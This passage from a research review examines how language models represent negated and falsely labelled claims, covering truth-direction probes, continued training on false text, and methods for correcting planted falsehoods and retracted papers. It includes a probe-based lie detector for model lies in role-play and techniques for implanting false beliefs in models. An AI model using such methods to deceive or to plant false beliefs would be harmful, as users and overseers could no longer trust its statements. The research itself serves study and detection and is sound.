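averaged over many questions. The left-hand term penalises departures from the consistency condition. Without the other term, a probe could score perfectly by answering 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term rewards it for giving one of the two versions a low probability. That term would not be enough by itself either, because a probe could satisfy it by calling every statement false.

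Suppose a probe gives the two versions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The loss is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. At 0.5 and 0.5 it is 0.25, and at 0.9 and 0.9 it is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. But 0.1 and 0.9 also give 0.01, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and kept the better result.

On average across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards particular options, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but that of CCS did not fall. A probe can therefore recover correct answers from a model whose output has become less reliable.

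The condition can exclude association, which has the same value for a claim and its negation. A probe that tracked association would give both a high probability or both a low one, and the loss would be large. The presence of "not" or "No" would satisfy the condition because it differs between the two versions. To remove this feature, CCS subtracts the average vector of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" vector, and does the same for the "No" versions.

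*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that once CCS has removed this most prominent difference, the next most prominent one need not be the model's knowledge. A record of what a set of documents states would be as consistent across negation as truth is, because if the training documents state that the Varn bridge opened in 1931, they don't also state that it did not. Consistency across negation therefore can't show whether a model represents the date as true or only represents that certain texts give it.

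### A general direction and a polarity-sensitive one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of why probes trained on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. They collected true and false statements on six topics, inserted "not" to make a negated version of each, and recorded the vectors at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. They then approximated each vector as

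μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the average vector for that topic and polarity. The vector t_G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for every statement. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. It follows the association column of the table above. Despite its name, it does not register whether a sentence contains "not", which the averages absorb.

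On this account, true and false affirmative statements differ by 2(t_G + t_P), and true and false negated statements differ by 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will point roughly along t_G + t_P. How well it separates negated statements then depends on

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe also works on negated statements if the vector t_G is longer than t_P. If t_P is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones, and if the two vectors are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones.

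Bürger and colleagues learned the two directions from affirmative and negated statements, then tested them on topics left out of the training data. The general direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The researchers found a similar pair of directions in several other models with between 7 and 27 billion weights. The general direction also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or" and on German translations, though they had used neither to learn it.

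The researchers built a lie detector from the general direction and a further direction that does reflect whether a statement contains "not". It classified 94% of statements on new topics correctly. They also tested it on role-play in which the model played characters such as an estate agent with a reason to hide a termite problem. One of the researchers sorted the model's replies by hand and kept 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies. The detector classified 94% of these correctly, compared with 79% for an ordinary linear probe and 73% for CCS.

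The two directions accounted for more than 60% of the truth-related variation in the vectors, but only about 10% of all variation. Bürger and colleagues did not test whether altering the activity along either direction changed the model's answers, so their results don't show that the model uses the directions.

### Layers, models and tasks

The balance between the two directions changes as a statement passes through the network. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured it in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%. By the middle layers, the general direction dominated and the polarity-sensitive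 direction's share was shrinking.

These shares correspond roughly to the squared lengths in the formula above, so they predict how probes trained on affirmative statements will behave on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10, the probes should score false negated statements above true ones, and Poulis and colleagues found AUROC values close to 0 there. Around layer 12, the probes should fail to separate true negated statements from false ones, as Bürger and colleagues had observed. In the middle layers the probes should succeed, and they did. The two equally strong directions that Bürger and colleagues described therefore seem to be a stage in how the model processes a sentence.

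The timing also fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that, in a Llama model of about the same size, information about the negated phrase reaches the last token of the prompt only around layer 14. A probe that reads the last token at an earlier layer may detect little more than whether the names are associated.

Whether a probe works on negated statements depends on the model as well as the layer. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, using the layer in each model where true and false statements were furthest apart. They set a low bar for success, an AUROC above 0.5. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in that model's instruction-tuned version. Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes for an inconsistency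 in the models. But Bao and colleagues tested each model at only one layer, so some of the differences may reflect how far each model had processed the statement by that layer.

A very small model seems not to make the change by the middle of its network. In an independent researcher's preprint, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) examined layer 14 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, about halfway through. A direction learned from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated statements, so the model did hold information about their truth.

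Vicidomini also found that a single direction works less well on facts the model may not have learned. With only affirmative statements, the direction scored 0.938 on a small set of common facts that the model could reproduce, and 0.792 on a set of more obscure facts, of which the model could reproduce about a third. A statement about the Varn bridge might therefore score low because the model has no clear information about it, not because the model represents it as false.

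The wording of the prompt can also change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the directions from the two prompts were almost perpendicular in many layers, so a probe built on one could fail on the other.

Probes did worse when the model had to work something out. In one task, the model read statements about how many cities in a list of five were in a given country. A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on two-city lists, which a model can judge without counting, scored 0.57 on the five-city lists. Truth directions may therefore be more dependable for recalled facts, such as the Varn bridge's date, than for conclusions the model has to work out from them.

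### Answers that don't match the probe

A model's answers may fail to distinguish true negated statements from false ones even when its internal activity does. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probes of internal activity with answers in six base models of 4 to 12 billion weights and in their post-trained versions, which had been trained further to act as assistants. The statements came in 748 pairs, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" (true) and "The city of Bokaro is not in India" (false). Each model judged whether each statement was true, and Laubrock recorded how strongly it favoured "True" over "False".

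The scores below are d′, a measure from the psychology of perception. d′ is 0 at chance and negative when the model favours "True" more for false statements than for true ones. A score of 4.54, the maximum here, means that all or nearly all pairs were in the right order. A general leaning towards "False" does not affect d′.

| Model | Probe, base | Answers, base | Probe, post-trained | Answers, post-trained |
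|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 4.54 | 0.80 | 4.54 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 4.54 | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.31 | 3.80 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4.54 | 0.06 | 4.34 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.54 | 1.97 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The probes scored at or near the maximum in every model. The OLMo 2 base model's answers reflected the distinction between true and false only weakly, with a true statement outranking a false one about 71% of the time. For Apertus the figure was about 27%, so false statements usually outranked true ones. Both models answered "False" to almost every statement. The Gemma base models seldom answered "True" or "False", which makes their scores less reliable. Post-training raised the scores of all four of these models, and the other two had no such weakness to correct.

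Laubrock interprets this as a readout problem, meaning that the base models had combined the fact with the negation but their answers didn't use the result. The high probe scores don't quite establish that, because Laubrock trained those probes on negated statements alone. A negated statement is true exactly when the city and country don't belong together, so a probe can score perfectly by detecting whether they do and reversing the answer. A probe trained on all four cases together would be a better test.

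Another result suggests that association played a large part in the base models. Laubrock trained another probe on affirmative statements and applied it to the negated ones. It tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example dialogues, the same kind of probe ranked them correctly, with a d′ of +0.69 and +3.05. The base models' answers may also have followed association, but Laubrock did not check this for individual statements.

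To find where fine-tuning had produced the improvement, Laubrock copied activation vectors from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's layer-12 vectors transferred 82% of the improvement. In Apertus, copying only the statement's vectors never transferred more than 23%, but copying the layer-10 vectors of the words after the statement transferred 96%. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, while in Apertus it mainly changed the processing that leads up to the answer.

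Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false among OLMo 2's roughly 940,000 fine-tuning conversations, and estimated that the fine-tuning data for Apertus contained about 2,300. These examples might explain why assistants now judge negated statements well, although finding them doesn't prove that they caused the improvement.

### Continued training on false answers

These studies examined facts that models had learned in ordinary training. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tracked what happens when later training contradicts such facts. They chose 52 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one, such as "cheetah" and "tiger" for the fastest animal. They rewrote the questions and answers in the style of news, forum posts, encyclopedias and other texts, then continued training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on these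 texts. The share of texts giving the wrong answer was 10, 50, 90 or 100%, and none of the texts was labeled as false.

Churina and colleagues define a model's belief as its preference between the two answers:

ΔLL = log P(correct answer | prompt) − log P(wrong answer | prompt)

A negative value means that the model favours the wrong answer. They also sorted the answers the models wrote into correct, wrong and ambiguous.

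When 10% of the texts were false, 5 to 9% of responses favoured the wrong answer. That share was 27 to 33% when half the texts were false and above 55% when 90% or all of them were, reaching about 64% in the largest model. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for false text from 50% upwards, but its detailed results don't support this. Ambiguous responses mostly stayed between 25 and 35%, so the training replaced correct answers with wrong ones more than it made the models undecided.

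Preferences often stayed stable for a long stretch of training, then flipped abruptly. With only false text, a shift was visible after about 1,000 steps (roughly 100,000 tokens). The logit lens, which Zhou and colleagues also used, showed that the wrong answers gained most of their advantage in the late layers. At layer 36, the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's averaged about −7.3 when all the text was false and −1.5 when half was, but was still positive when a tenth was.

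Churina and colleagues then copied the original model's vector at the end of the prompt into the retrained model. This restored the preference for the correct answer in up to 57% of cases. The retrained model's later layers could evidently still use a correct signal, but since that signal came from the original model, the result doesn't show that the retrained model still represented the truth.

Whether ΔLL measures belief is also debatable, since a model could come to expect "tiger" in such texts without treating it as true elsewhere. The models did give the wrong answers to differently worded prompts, and their commonsense reasoning got worse. But the training also damaged their ability to follow formatting instructions, so not every change in their answers reflects a change in what they treat as true.

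### What a probe can show about belief

A successful probe shows that a simple classifier can recover a property from a model's activity. Testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention. Laubrock tried one by shifting the vector at the answer position along the truth direction. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, this moved the answers the expected way, and by more than comparable shifts in other directions did. It had no reliable effect in the base models. Laubrock treats the test as a consistency check, because the truth direction in the fine-tuned models was nearly the same as the direction along which the answers vary.

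A failed probe is weaker evidence, because a linear probe on the last token can miss information at another position or information that no single direction captures. Poulis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their work. They tested only models with up to about 9 billion weights, so their layer-by-layer results may not hold for much larger ones.

Belief in the behavioural sense depends on what the model does across many situations. A probe can help explain that behaviour, or show that a model asserts something it represents as false. By itself, a high probe score for "The Varn bridge opened in 1931" could reflect belief or only an association between the bridge and the year.

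Scoring the negated sentence as well would help separate these possibilities. If a model trained on labelled documents represents the date as true, a sound probe should score "The Varn bridge opened in 1931" high and "The Varn bridge did not open in 1931" low. If the model represents the date as false, the scores should be reversed. Two high scores would suggest that the probe is picking up association. None of these studies ran this test on a model trained on documents labelled false.

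Even a clear result would be ambiguous, because a model might represent the date as true within a story. Poulis and colleagues cite Ying and colleagues (2026), who identify the difference between empirical, logical and fictional truth as a limit on how well probes generalise. A probe for labelled claims would therefore need training examples from well-known fiction, such as "Sherlock Holmes lived at 221B Baker Street", classed as not literally true.

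## How a learned falsehood can be corrected or prevented

A developer who wants to correct a model that gives 1931 for the Varn bridge may have any of four aims:

- stop the model from asserting the claim, whatever it answers instead
- teach it that the claim is false, so that it can contradict a user who repeats it
- teach it the true alternative, for example that the bridge opened in 1934
- repair the conclusions it draws from the claim, such as that lorries were crossing the river at Varn in 1932

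Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. A model can learn to answer "1934" and still write a history of the town in which lorries cross the bridge in 1932. After a retraction, the true date may be unknown, which leaves no alternative to teach.

### Leaving the claim out, or penalising it

The simplest approach is to keep training the model on other text and hope the claim fades. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model that they had trained to give false capitals for some countries. They trained it for another 2,048 steps on geography statements that didn't mention those countries. Across three runs, the number of answers beginning with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Tian and Rizoiu don't explain the rise, but the extra statements may have given the model more practice with the kind of sentence it had learned the false capitals from.

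Larger models also retained the false claims after further training on fresh background text. Llama-3.1-8B still gave the false capital for 11 of 12 countries, and Gemma-2-9B for all 12.

A model can also stop repeating a false detail that still affects its answers. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over fires allegedly lit on purpose. When the researchers asked how many people had been charged, the models answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies partway through training, but in only 3 of 48 at the end. Most of the replies that had earlier given 183 now gave 133.

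The researchers then compared each reply with two thresholds, 50 and 100, both well above the true count. Replies fell on the wrong side in 78 of 96 comparisons partway through training and in 86 at the end. The number also rose for models trained on neutral text, from 55 to 68, so the posts don't explain all the errors. But a search of the answers for "183" would have suggested that the falsehood was disappearing.

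Developers can instead penalise the claim directly, as Hosseini and colleagues did in 2021 with their unlikelihood term. The term lowers the score of the word to avoid in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so it barely affects a word that is already unlikely. It also raises the scores of other words in proportion to their own probabilities. The model therefore produces whatever was next most likely, whether or not it is true. The penalty can stop an assertion without supplying a sound alternative, as Yoon and colleagues found with a similar penalty.

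Knowledge editing, which changes particular facts in a model's weights, suits a developer who knows the right answer. According to Penman, editors in the family of MEND, a 2022 method, overwrite the old answer with a desired one. After a retraction, the developer would have to install an answer such as "the date is unknown". Unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never trained on a text, which is closer to what a retraction requires. But a model that has only unlearned a claim can't warn a user who brings it up.

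### Training on the truth

Training on true statements about the same subjects worked much better than leaving the claim out. After 2,048 steps on the correct capitals, Tian and Rizoiu's small models preferred the true capital to the false one in at least 96% of comparisons. The correction also lasted in Llama and Gemma, with one run each. Both models stated all 12 capitals correctly, and neither gave a false one on 48 test questions after a further stage of training that didn't mention the countries.

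Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game to test whether decisions also recovered. The board shows eight city cards, one of which names the capital of a given country. The model can't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is among four named cities, and a fixed rule picks the card that best fits the answers. The rule can still pick the right card if one answer is wrong. Picking at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

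In one version of the experiment, the earlier training replaced all the true statements about the chosen countries with false ones. Before correction, the models still picked the right card between 81 and 94% of the time. After correction, they preferred the true capital on nearly every direct question but picked the right card only 10.8% of the time. Models that never trained on the false statements picked the right card 88.4% of the time after the same correction.

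The corrected models rarely went back to the false capitals, picking them on 25 of 825 boards. But their yes-or-no answers had become uninformative, since the models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it was incorrect.

Some of this loss could have come from the extra training itself, so Tian and Rizoiu also measured the effect of an equal amount of training on background text. Relative to that baseline, the misled models lost 27 to 72 percentage points more accuracy from correction than the models that had learned only the truth. Having learned the falsehood therefore affected how a model responded to the correction, though the experiment doesn't show why.

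The damage was milder when the false statements had appeared alongside true ones. The corrected models again preferred the true capital almost every time, and their accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8% to 82.7%. They did better than models that had learned only the truth in some runs and worse in others.

Correction changed the models' top answer, but the false one was still easy to elicit. When told to play as if the false capital were the right one, the corrected models picked it on 125 of 165 boards, while models without the false training picked it on 72.

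The collapse in the game may not be typical, because it comes from three runs of one model with 1.5 billion weights. Corrected Llama and Gemma models also lost the ability to make decisions based on the facts. But copies that had never seen the falsehoods lost it too, so narrow and repetitive training may have been the cause in those models.

Putting the truth in the prompt was more reliable. In a small trial with one corrected model, adding the true capital to the prompt raised the number of correct choices from 43 to 55 out of 55, while adding an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44.

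### Teaching a model that a text is fictional

True statements about capitals give the model a better answer, but they don't teach it that the earlier texts were unreliable. For an invented person such as the dentist Brennan Reeve Holloway, there is no better answer, so the model has to learn that he is fictional. Labels on the documents did not teach it this. Penman tried two methods that train the model on how it should answer, and both worked much better than the labels.

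Both methods use a teacher, which is the same Qwen3-8B model with the document's fictional status and the true facts in its prompt. The student has no such prompt. Training compares the two models' probabilities for each next token t, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σₜ P_student(t) log [P_student(t) / P_teacher(t)]

The divergence is zero when the student's and teacher's probabilities match, and it grows when the student gives a high probability to words that have a low probability under the teacher. If the student gives a word a probability of 0.8 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that word adds about 3.5 to the divergence.

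In-context distillation, the simpler method, trains the student on the documents and the teacher's answers at the same time. The student minimises the ordinary prediction loss on the documents plus a multiple of the divergence on questions about them. Unlike training on the labelled documents alone, this rewards the student for treating the claim as false outside the documents. But every new subject needs its own questions and teacher answers.

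Penman's own method, called Goggles, aims to avoid that work. It trains a separate module that changes how a model learns from documents, in these steps:

1. Penman generated about 40,000 documents on 4,000 subjects, with about ten questions on each, and added four larger sets of existing documents. The teacher answered the questions, and Penman stored its probabilities.
2. A fresh LoRA adapter trains on unlabelled documents about one of these subjects. The ordinary loss gives a gradient g, which indicates how to change the adapter's weights to predict the text better.
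3. The module computes a correction r from three inputs: the activity entering each part of the adapter, the gradient arriving there and the adapter's current output. The adapter then updates its weights using g + r instead of g.
4. After 20 such updates, Penman compares the student's answers with the stored ones. On questions about the documents, the student should match the teacher that treats them as fiction. On unrelated questions, it should match the original model.
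5. The mismatch becomes the module's own loss. Penman calculates how different corrections would have reduced it and adjusts the module's weights. Doing this for a whole training run would take too much memory, so the calculation covers only two short stretches of three updates each.
6. Over 700 rounds, the training runs become longer. Penman then freezes the module and uses it on new documents, without labels, questions or a teacher.

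After training, the module can be removed, leaving an ordinary adapter. The method avoids the problem with labels because the update no longer depends only on the prediction loss. The document's text still pushes the model towards predicting the claim, but the correction pushes it towards calling the claim fictional when asked.

Penman trained one module with a teacher that called the documents fictional and another with a teacher that attributed them to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table gives the share of answers that resisted the claim. With ordinary finetuning on labelled documents, that share averaged about 0.09 across the same four sets.

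| Test set | Goggles, "fictional" | Goggles, "safety test" | In-context distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheeran | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.99 ± 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Dentist | 0.76 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Novelists | 0.89 ± 0.06 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | not tested |
| Mixed | 0.94 ± 0.03 | 0.98 ± 0.02 | not tested |

In-context distillation was about as accurate as Goggles on Sheeran and more accurate on the dentist. (Penman's appendix gives slightly different Sheeran scores, 0.90 for both distillation and the "fictional" module, but the comparison comes out the same.) Penman left distillation out of the other two tests because their 74 subjects would have needed about 1,000 new questions. The advantage of Goggles is therefore that it can be reused.

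Training a module takes a lot of compute before it can be reused. One module took about 12 hours on 16 H100 graphics processors, or roughly 190 processor-hours. A developer has to repeat the training for each base model, each adapter design and each message, such as "fictional" or "part of a safety test". For a handful of false claims, distillation would probably take less compute.

The modules did little damage to the model's general performance, and scores on two general tests stayed within the margin of error of the original model's. Among answers that resisted the claim, the adapters trained through the "safety test" module named Redwood Research in 79% of those about the dentist and 10% of those about Sheeran. The test also included neutral questions about Sheeran, and the adapters never named Redwood Research when answering them. The model had apparently learned the claim's source as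 information it could use when relevant, although the teacher's answers had also shown it when to mention the source.

Penman reports that the effect persists under further finetuning towards the claim. Resistance to the Sheeran and dentist claims stayed high throughout 656 steps of training on documents that presented them as true, but the module was correcting the gradient for those documents the whole time. A harder test would be to remove the module and continue ordinary finetuning on the same documents.

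It is also unclear how widely the method works. Penman tested it only on adapters for one model with 8 billion weights. The module had trained on four document sets from the same collection as the Sheeran and dentist sets, and on short texts in the same format as those about the novelists, so the tests involve new subjects but the same kinds of document. Penman warns that the effect disappears when the learning rate is lower than the one used to train the module. This is hard to reconcile with the Sheeran and dentist runs, which used a tenth of that rate and still scored well.

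Penman's tests also consisted of questions about the claims, so they don't show whether a model would correctly complete longer tasks that depend on those claims. The module can't detect falsehoods, so a developer has to decide which documents to pass through it, just as someone has to decide which documents to label.

### Retracted scientific papers

Retracted scientific papers are a natural example of officially withdrawn text. A model's training data may contain a retracted paper, later papers that cite it and perhaps the journal's retraction notice, which often appears on a separate page. If the model then relies on the paper, it may not have learned of the retraction, or it may have learned of it but failed to apply that information. The difference matters because, as Thelwall (2026) explains in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, a better prompt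 might bring the information out if the model has learned it.

A retraction also doesn't mean that a paper's findings are false. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) sorted about 12,650 probable matches between retraction records and a training collection by the reasons given in the retraction notices. Errors or unreliable results were a reason in 27% of cases, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%, and notices often gave several reasons. A plagiarised result may well be correct, so the right response to a retracted paper is usually to warn about the retraction and look for other evidence rather than deny the findings.

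Training text often includes a claim without its later correction. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers used for training, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, roughly a third of those he searched for. For 79% of them, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. These figures need independent confirmation because an AI model did the checking and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring tool. Models also train on news and other web pages, which may report retractions that the scientific collection omits.

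Thelwall therefore chose papers whose retractions should have been easy to learn about. He gave three open models, without internet access, the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers. All had been retracted before October 2023 and had attracted wide attention online before or after their retraction. GPT OSS 120B identified 18% as retracted, Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%.

Guessing does not explain the correct answers. All three models correctly identified the same 14 papers as retracted, whereas by chance they would have agreed on fewer than one. They very rarely labelled an intact paper as retracted. But their explanations were often wrong, even when the verdict was right.

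The other answers don't prove that the models hadn't learned about the retractions. The models often justified a "no" by noting that the abstract didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they had searched the prompt instead of recalling what they had learned. Thelwall suggests that a model may store the information but seldom connect it to a title and abstract. That would resemble the one-way recall that finetuned models show for other facts.

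Sometimes a model seems to have learned about a retraction but not which papers it covers. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 publications. The list included retracted and intact papers by one researcher with many retractions, and papers by other people who shared his surname and initial. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of the researcher's intact papers, compared with about 4.5% of the other people's papers. The chatbots may have associated retraction with the researcher and so applied it to his intact papers too.

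Evidence that models fail to apply what they know is harder to obtain. In *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari, Katsirea and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT 4o-mini to assess the quality of 217 retracted or otherwise doubtful papers, 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or other concerns. The 161 papers in Thelwall's later test came from this set, so if ChatGPT 4o-mini knew of as many of the retractions as the open models did, it left out information it had. But it is a different model, and asking it to judge quality doesn't show which retractions it knew of.

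The same study tested individual claims from retracted papers. According to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, ChatGPT judged them true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false in only 1% of cases. A claim from a retracted paper may still be true, so the low rate of "false" is not in itself a failure. It is more worrying that ChatGPT endorsed the claims so often, at least for papers retracted because of their results.

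When the notice is in the prompt, models usually apply it. Three papers in Thelwall's comparison group had "RETRACTED:" at the start of their titles, and the three models recognised this in eight of nine cases when they had the full text. Gracia ran a larger test on corrections to EU law, showing five models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages and asking which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, and the four larger ones mostly picked whichever came second. When each version had its date and a note saying whether it was the original or the correction, those four chose correctly at least 99% of the time. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, did so 65% of the time.

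Gracia acknowledges that the labels made his task easy because they practically gave the answer. Still, the contrast suggests that larger models mainly lack the information. Their answers also seldom indicate that it is missing. When Gracia asked about the same passages without supplying either version, only one of 295 answers did so.

Internet access didn't solve the problem of missing information in 2025, though it should help. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked for overviews of the topic and a summary of the paper, then whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for eight papers. Three tools designed for research didn't get all five right for any paper, perhaps because their databases were out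 of date. Labenbacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the tools had failed to find the retraction notices or had found them and mishandled them.

A tool can also avoid retracted papers without recognising that they were retracted. *AI misuse of retracted literature* describes a test with 93 questions, each based on a retracted stem-cell paper. ChatGPT-4o based 74 of its answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper behind each question, so DeepSeek's count may be low only because it didn't find the papers.

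Gracia proposes that training collections include a field linking each document to its correction or retraction notice, so that developers can drop, replace or flag the text. He did not test how a flag affects training. The experiments on text labeled false suggest that a flag alone would do little when the finding is plausible, as published findings usually are. Dropping a retracted paper should work better, but later papers may repeat its findings, and a model trained without the notice still can't warn a user who asks about the paper. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend checking the model's answers against retraction databases, a step that doesn't depend on what the model learned.

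Such a check should distinguish relying on a retracted paper from discussing it. *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for AI systems that do scientific work:

R = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all papers cited as support)

If the system cites no papers as support, the denominator is set to 1. A review that cites 20 papers as support, including three retracted ones without a warning, scores 0.85. A review that explains why a journal withdrew those three papers would lose no points. Most papers on most topics are sound, so a system that never checks for retractions can still score close to 1. The score is therefore informative mainly on contested topics and those prone to fraud.

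## How people understand, remember and correct negated claims

People can also remember a claim but forget that it was false. The mistake could arise when they read the negation or much later, when they try to recall it, and psychologists have studied both.

### Reading a sentence with "not"

In sentence-picture verification, a person reads a sentence, looks at a picture and presses a key for "true" or "false". Clark and Chase (1972) used sentences about a star and a plus sign, one above the other. They explained the response times with a model in which the reader turns the sentence and the picture into simple statements and compares them part by part. In this model, the reader stores "The star is not above the plus" as a core, "the star is above the plus", with a "not" attached, and checks the core first.

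Suppose the picture has the star on top. Let t be the time for a true affirmative sentence, m the extra time when the core doesn't match the picture, and n the extra time for a negation.

| Sentence | Verdict | Predicted time |
|---|---|---|
| The star is above the plus | true | t |
| The plus is above the star | false | t + m |
| The star is not above the plus | false | t + n |
| The plus is not above the star | true | t + n + m |

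A true negated sentence should take longest to check against a picture, because the claim it negates doesn't match the picture. According to *Verifying Negative Sentences*, some studies find this, but in others people confirm true negated sentences faster than they reject false ones. That would make sense if readers changed "not above" into "below" before looking at the picture. People differ in whether they do this, and training can switch them from one strategy to the other.

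Response times show only the end of the process. In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification*, Fischler, Bloom and colleagues (1983) recorded electrical activity at the scalp while people judged sentences such as "A sparrow is not a vehicle". They measured a negative shift in voltage about 250 to 450 milliseconds after the last noun appeared. This shift resembles the N400, a brain response that is usually larger when a word doesn't fit what came before.

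The shift was larger after false affirmative sentences and true negated sentences, so it depended on whether the two nouns belonged together, not on whether the sentence was true. Fischler and colleagues concluded that people deal with a negation only after understanding the claim it negates.

Ettinger took the simple sentences in her tests of BERT from this study, so the comparison between BERT and people is unusually direct. Both BERT's predictions and people's early brain responses favor the related word even after "not". But people can still take "not" into account before they press a key.

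Kaup and colleagues proposed a similar order, in which a person who reads "The door is not open" first pictures an open door and then the actual situation, a closed one. *Do Not Resonate with Actions* uses Kaup and colleagues' data to estimate that this change happens about 1,500 milliseconds after the sentence begins.

*Event-related potential correlates of negation in a sentence-picture verification paradigm* reports some of the best evidence for a delay in processing negation. When a picture appeared 250 milliseconds after the sentence, the N400 depended on whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object, with or without a negation. When the picture appeared after 1,500 milliseconds, the N400 also depended on the negation and on whether the sentence was true.

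But the delay may partly reflect the odd sentences that researchers use. Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) compared negations that reject something a reader might believe with negations that have little point. As *Contrary to Expectations* explains, scuba-diving could plausibly be dangerous, so it is useful to say that with proper equipment it isn't, but there is little point in saying that bulletproof vests aren't dangerous. When the negation was useful, a word that made the sentence false produced a larger N400 than one that made it true, as in affirmative sentences. *Brain responses to negated and affirmative meanings in the auditory modality* notes that this difference did not appear when the negation had little point.

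"Not" can therefore affect how people process a word within about 400 milliseconds, though they may not have judged whether the sentence is true by then. *Pragmatic skills predict online counterfactual comprehension* argues that the N400 reflects how well a word matches what the reader expects, and doesn't directly register truth. If so, Fischler and colleagues' readers may have expected "bird" after "sparrow" because nothing in the sentence suggested a better continuation.

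Researchers still disagree about the two-step account, which holds that people have to represent the rejected situation before the actual one. *Do Not Resonate with Actions* found that negation changed the motor system's response to sentences about actions after only 500 to 700 milliseconds, a stage at which the two-step account predicts no difference. On the other side, *"Looking at" Negation* cites studies in which negated sentences took longer to process than affirmative ones even in a supportive context.

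### A detachable "not"

How people store a negated claim may depend on whether the negated word has an obvious opposite. *"I am not guilty" vs "I am innocent"* (Mayo, Schul and Burnstein, 2004) compared two models of how people store negations. In the schema-plus-tag model, a person stores "Tom is not guilty" as the idea that Tom is guilty plus a separate "not", which they can later forget. In the fusion model, the person stores the claim as "Tom is innocent", with no separate "not" to forget.

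In their main experiment, Israeli students read Hebrew descriptions of people, such as "Tom is not a tidy person". After each description, they judged whether a behaviour, such as keeping clothes neatly folded, fitted it. Some students saw only traits with a ready opposite, such as "tidy" and "messy", while others saw traits without one, such as "responsible" or "romantic".

The negation was the word "not" for some students and, for others, a red background that meant the description was incorrect. The background is a false label in the strict sense because it leaves the wording of the claim unchanged.

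When a trait had an opposite, students accepted behaviour that fitted the negated description faster than they rejected behaviour that didn't, as the fusion model predicts. When it had no opposite, they were faster to reject than to accept. If a man was described as not romantic, they rejected behaviour such as "He brings her flowers" faster than they accepted behaviour such as "He forgets her birthday". The negated word had apparently brought romantic behaviour to mind. The response times come only from correct answers, so the students had understood the negations.

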